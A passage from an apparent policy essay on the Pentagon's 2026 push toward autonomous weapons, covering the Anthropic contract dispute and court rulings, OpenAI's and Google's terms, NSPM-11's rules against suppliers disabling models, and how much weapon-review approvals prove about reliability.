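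Hegseth is building a headquarters to speed up the use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to start work by October 1. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can set up such a command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The command might need legislation to control its own budget and purchases. If Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the planners' memo.

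The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. It does not mention removing human approval, and remotely piloted drones would serve it as well as autonomous ones. The Senate's draft would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The risk is that an organisation created to field autonomous weapons quickly would also judge whether they were ready. Even honest testers would be delaying their own commander's programme each time they asked for another thousand trials.

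### Anthropic's refusal

The companies that supply the AI can also set conditions, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. Its large language model, Claude, reached classified military networks partly through Palantir. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

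On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions. In a public statement on February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but objected that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough for them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

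The Pentagon held that commanders answerable to an elected government should decide how to fight, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Its spokesman said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in illegal surveillance. It still wanted the unrestricted clause because it considered the limits already set by law.

Each side had a good point. No military wants to ask a supplier's permission in the middle of a war, and voters can't remove a chief executive. But a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose isn't commanding anybody, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The Pentagon's assurance also weakened its case a little, because a ban on something it didn't intend to do would have made little difference to it. It may have wanted to be able to change its mind, and that possibility worried Anthropic.

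Anthropic's argument was about reliability, so tests could confirm or refute it, unlike the objections of Heyns or Asaro. It deserves some weight because the company knows its models well and was risking a large customer. But a reputation for caution has commercial value, and the statement contained no error rate. The argument was also about general-purpose language models, so it would apply to using Claude to judge what a truck's crew intends, but not to the separate model that recognises the truck.

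On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Liang calls the Pentagon's measures unprecedented. One of the laws involved defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The department had not publicly used that law before against an American company of this kind. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought the military was crossing the company's red lines. Anthropic replied that it couldn't access a model running on the military's classified systems.

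Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, because it gave more weight to the military's control over wartime purchasing than to one company's financial losses. After these rulings, Anthropic could still work with other agencies but was shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court had to consider whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

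### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but the part of the contract that OpenAI published bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition has little effect on its own, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control over every strike. Once the three officials had approved a weapon, the contract would seem to permit this use. OpenAI said that the agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a weaker directive wouldn't loosen the terms. That would preserve the 2023 rules on testing and review, but those rules allow the military to delegate the decision to fire.

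OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. This is a fair safeguard against a drone with a language model on board, but not against Maven, which runs on servers far from the weapons and sends them orders over a network. A theatre-wide system that decided when to fire could run entirely in the cloud.

In 2018, after its employees protested against Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI in classified settings for any lawful purpose. The reported contract describes the system as not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. "Appropriate" is as flexible here as in the directive, and without a veto Google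 could do little if it disagreed with the Pentagon's interpretation.

Even Anthropic's stricter wording, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, would probably not have stopped a commander from approving, with one click, a list of 40 launchers that Claude had drawn up. Suppliers' terms are also easy to replace, as OpenAI's agreement showed. They can delay a particular use or make it public, but one company's refusal can't keep a person in charge of Maven while other companies sell similar models.

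NSPM-11 turned part of the dispute into policy. It requires the military to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

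The rule on changes is good for safety. If a supplier could quietly replace a model after the tests, a commander could learn almost nothing about the new version from 3,000 clean trials of the old one. The rule on disabling is harder to judge. A battery whose software stops working in the middle of an attack is in serious danger, and a foreign government might pressure a company to cause that. But a supplier is often the first to discover a fault. If its engineers found that a model marked water tankers as launchers, they would have to persuade the government to switch it off. A contract could require the supplier to report dangerous faults within hours, and could name an officer who must respond.

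It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids restrictions like Anthropic's. A contract term doesn't disable anything, but a model trained to refuse certain targeting requests might count as preventing use, and suppliers who want to keep their contracts have a reason to assume that it does. CSIS would go further and have the military own the software that directs its weapons, partly to protect it from chief executives' decisions. That would settle who can disable the software, but the government would then have to find the software's faults itself.

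### Whether permission will come, and how much it would prove

The events of 2026 make delegation more likely than it looked a year earlier. The targeting doctrine anticipates it, the Army wants "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, and the remaining large suppliers have accepted terms that wouldn't prevent it. The Pentagon's repeated assurances, the Senate's draft, a new Congress and the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen all weigh against it. None of these is a binding ban, but an official who approved a standing order for Maven would have to explain the decision to many people.

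The first offensive weapons to get open approval will therefore probably be drones and munitions with a limited range, which fit the directive's idea of a weapon. Maven could change more gradually, as commanders approve longer target lists with fewer clicks and let the software choose when to fire. None of these steps would need the three officials' agreement. By the time anybody proposed removing the commanders' approval, it might prevent so few strikes that removing it would seem like a minor change.

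Approval would show that some officials were satisfied, but how strongly it suggests a system is reliable depends on how often they refuse. Suppose half of the systems they review are reliable enough. If the officials approve every good system and one bad system in ten, an approved system has a 91 percent chance of being good. If they are under pressure and approve eight bad systems in ten, the chance is 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent before review. The department doesn't appear to publish how many systems its reviewers have turned down.

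An official's signature also adds no evidence to the tests behind it. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" without setting a number, so officials could in good faith approve a system after only 300 trials without a failure. A waiver would let the system into service sooner with the same faults. Permitting "any lawful use" only settles what the Pentagon may ask a model to do, and a lawful order to destroy launchers can still end with a missile hitting a water tanker.
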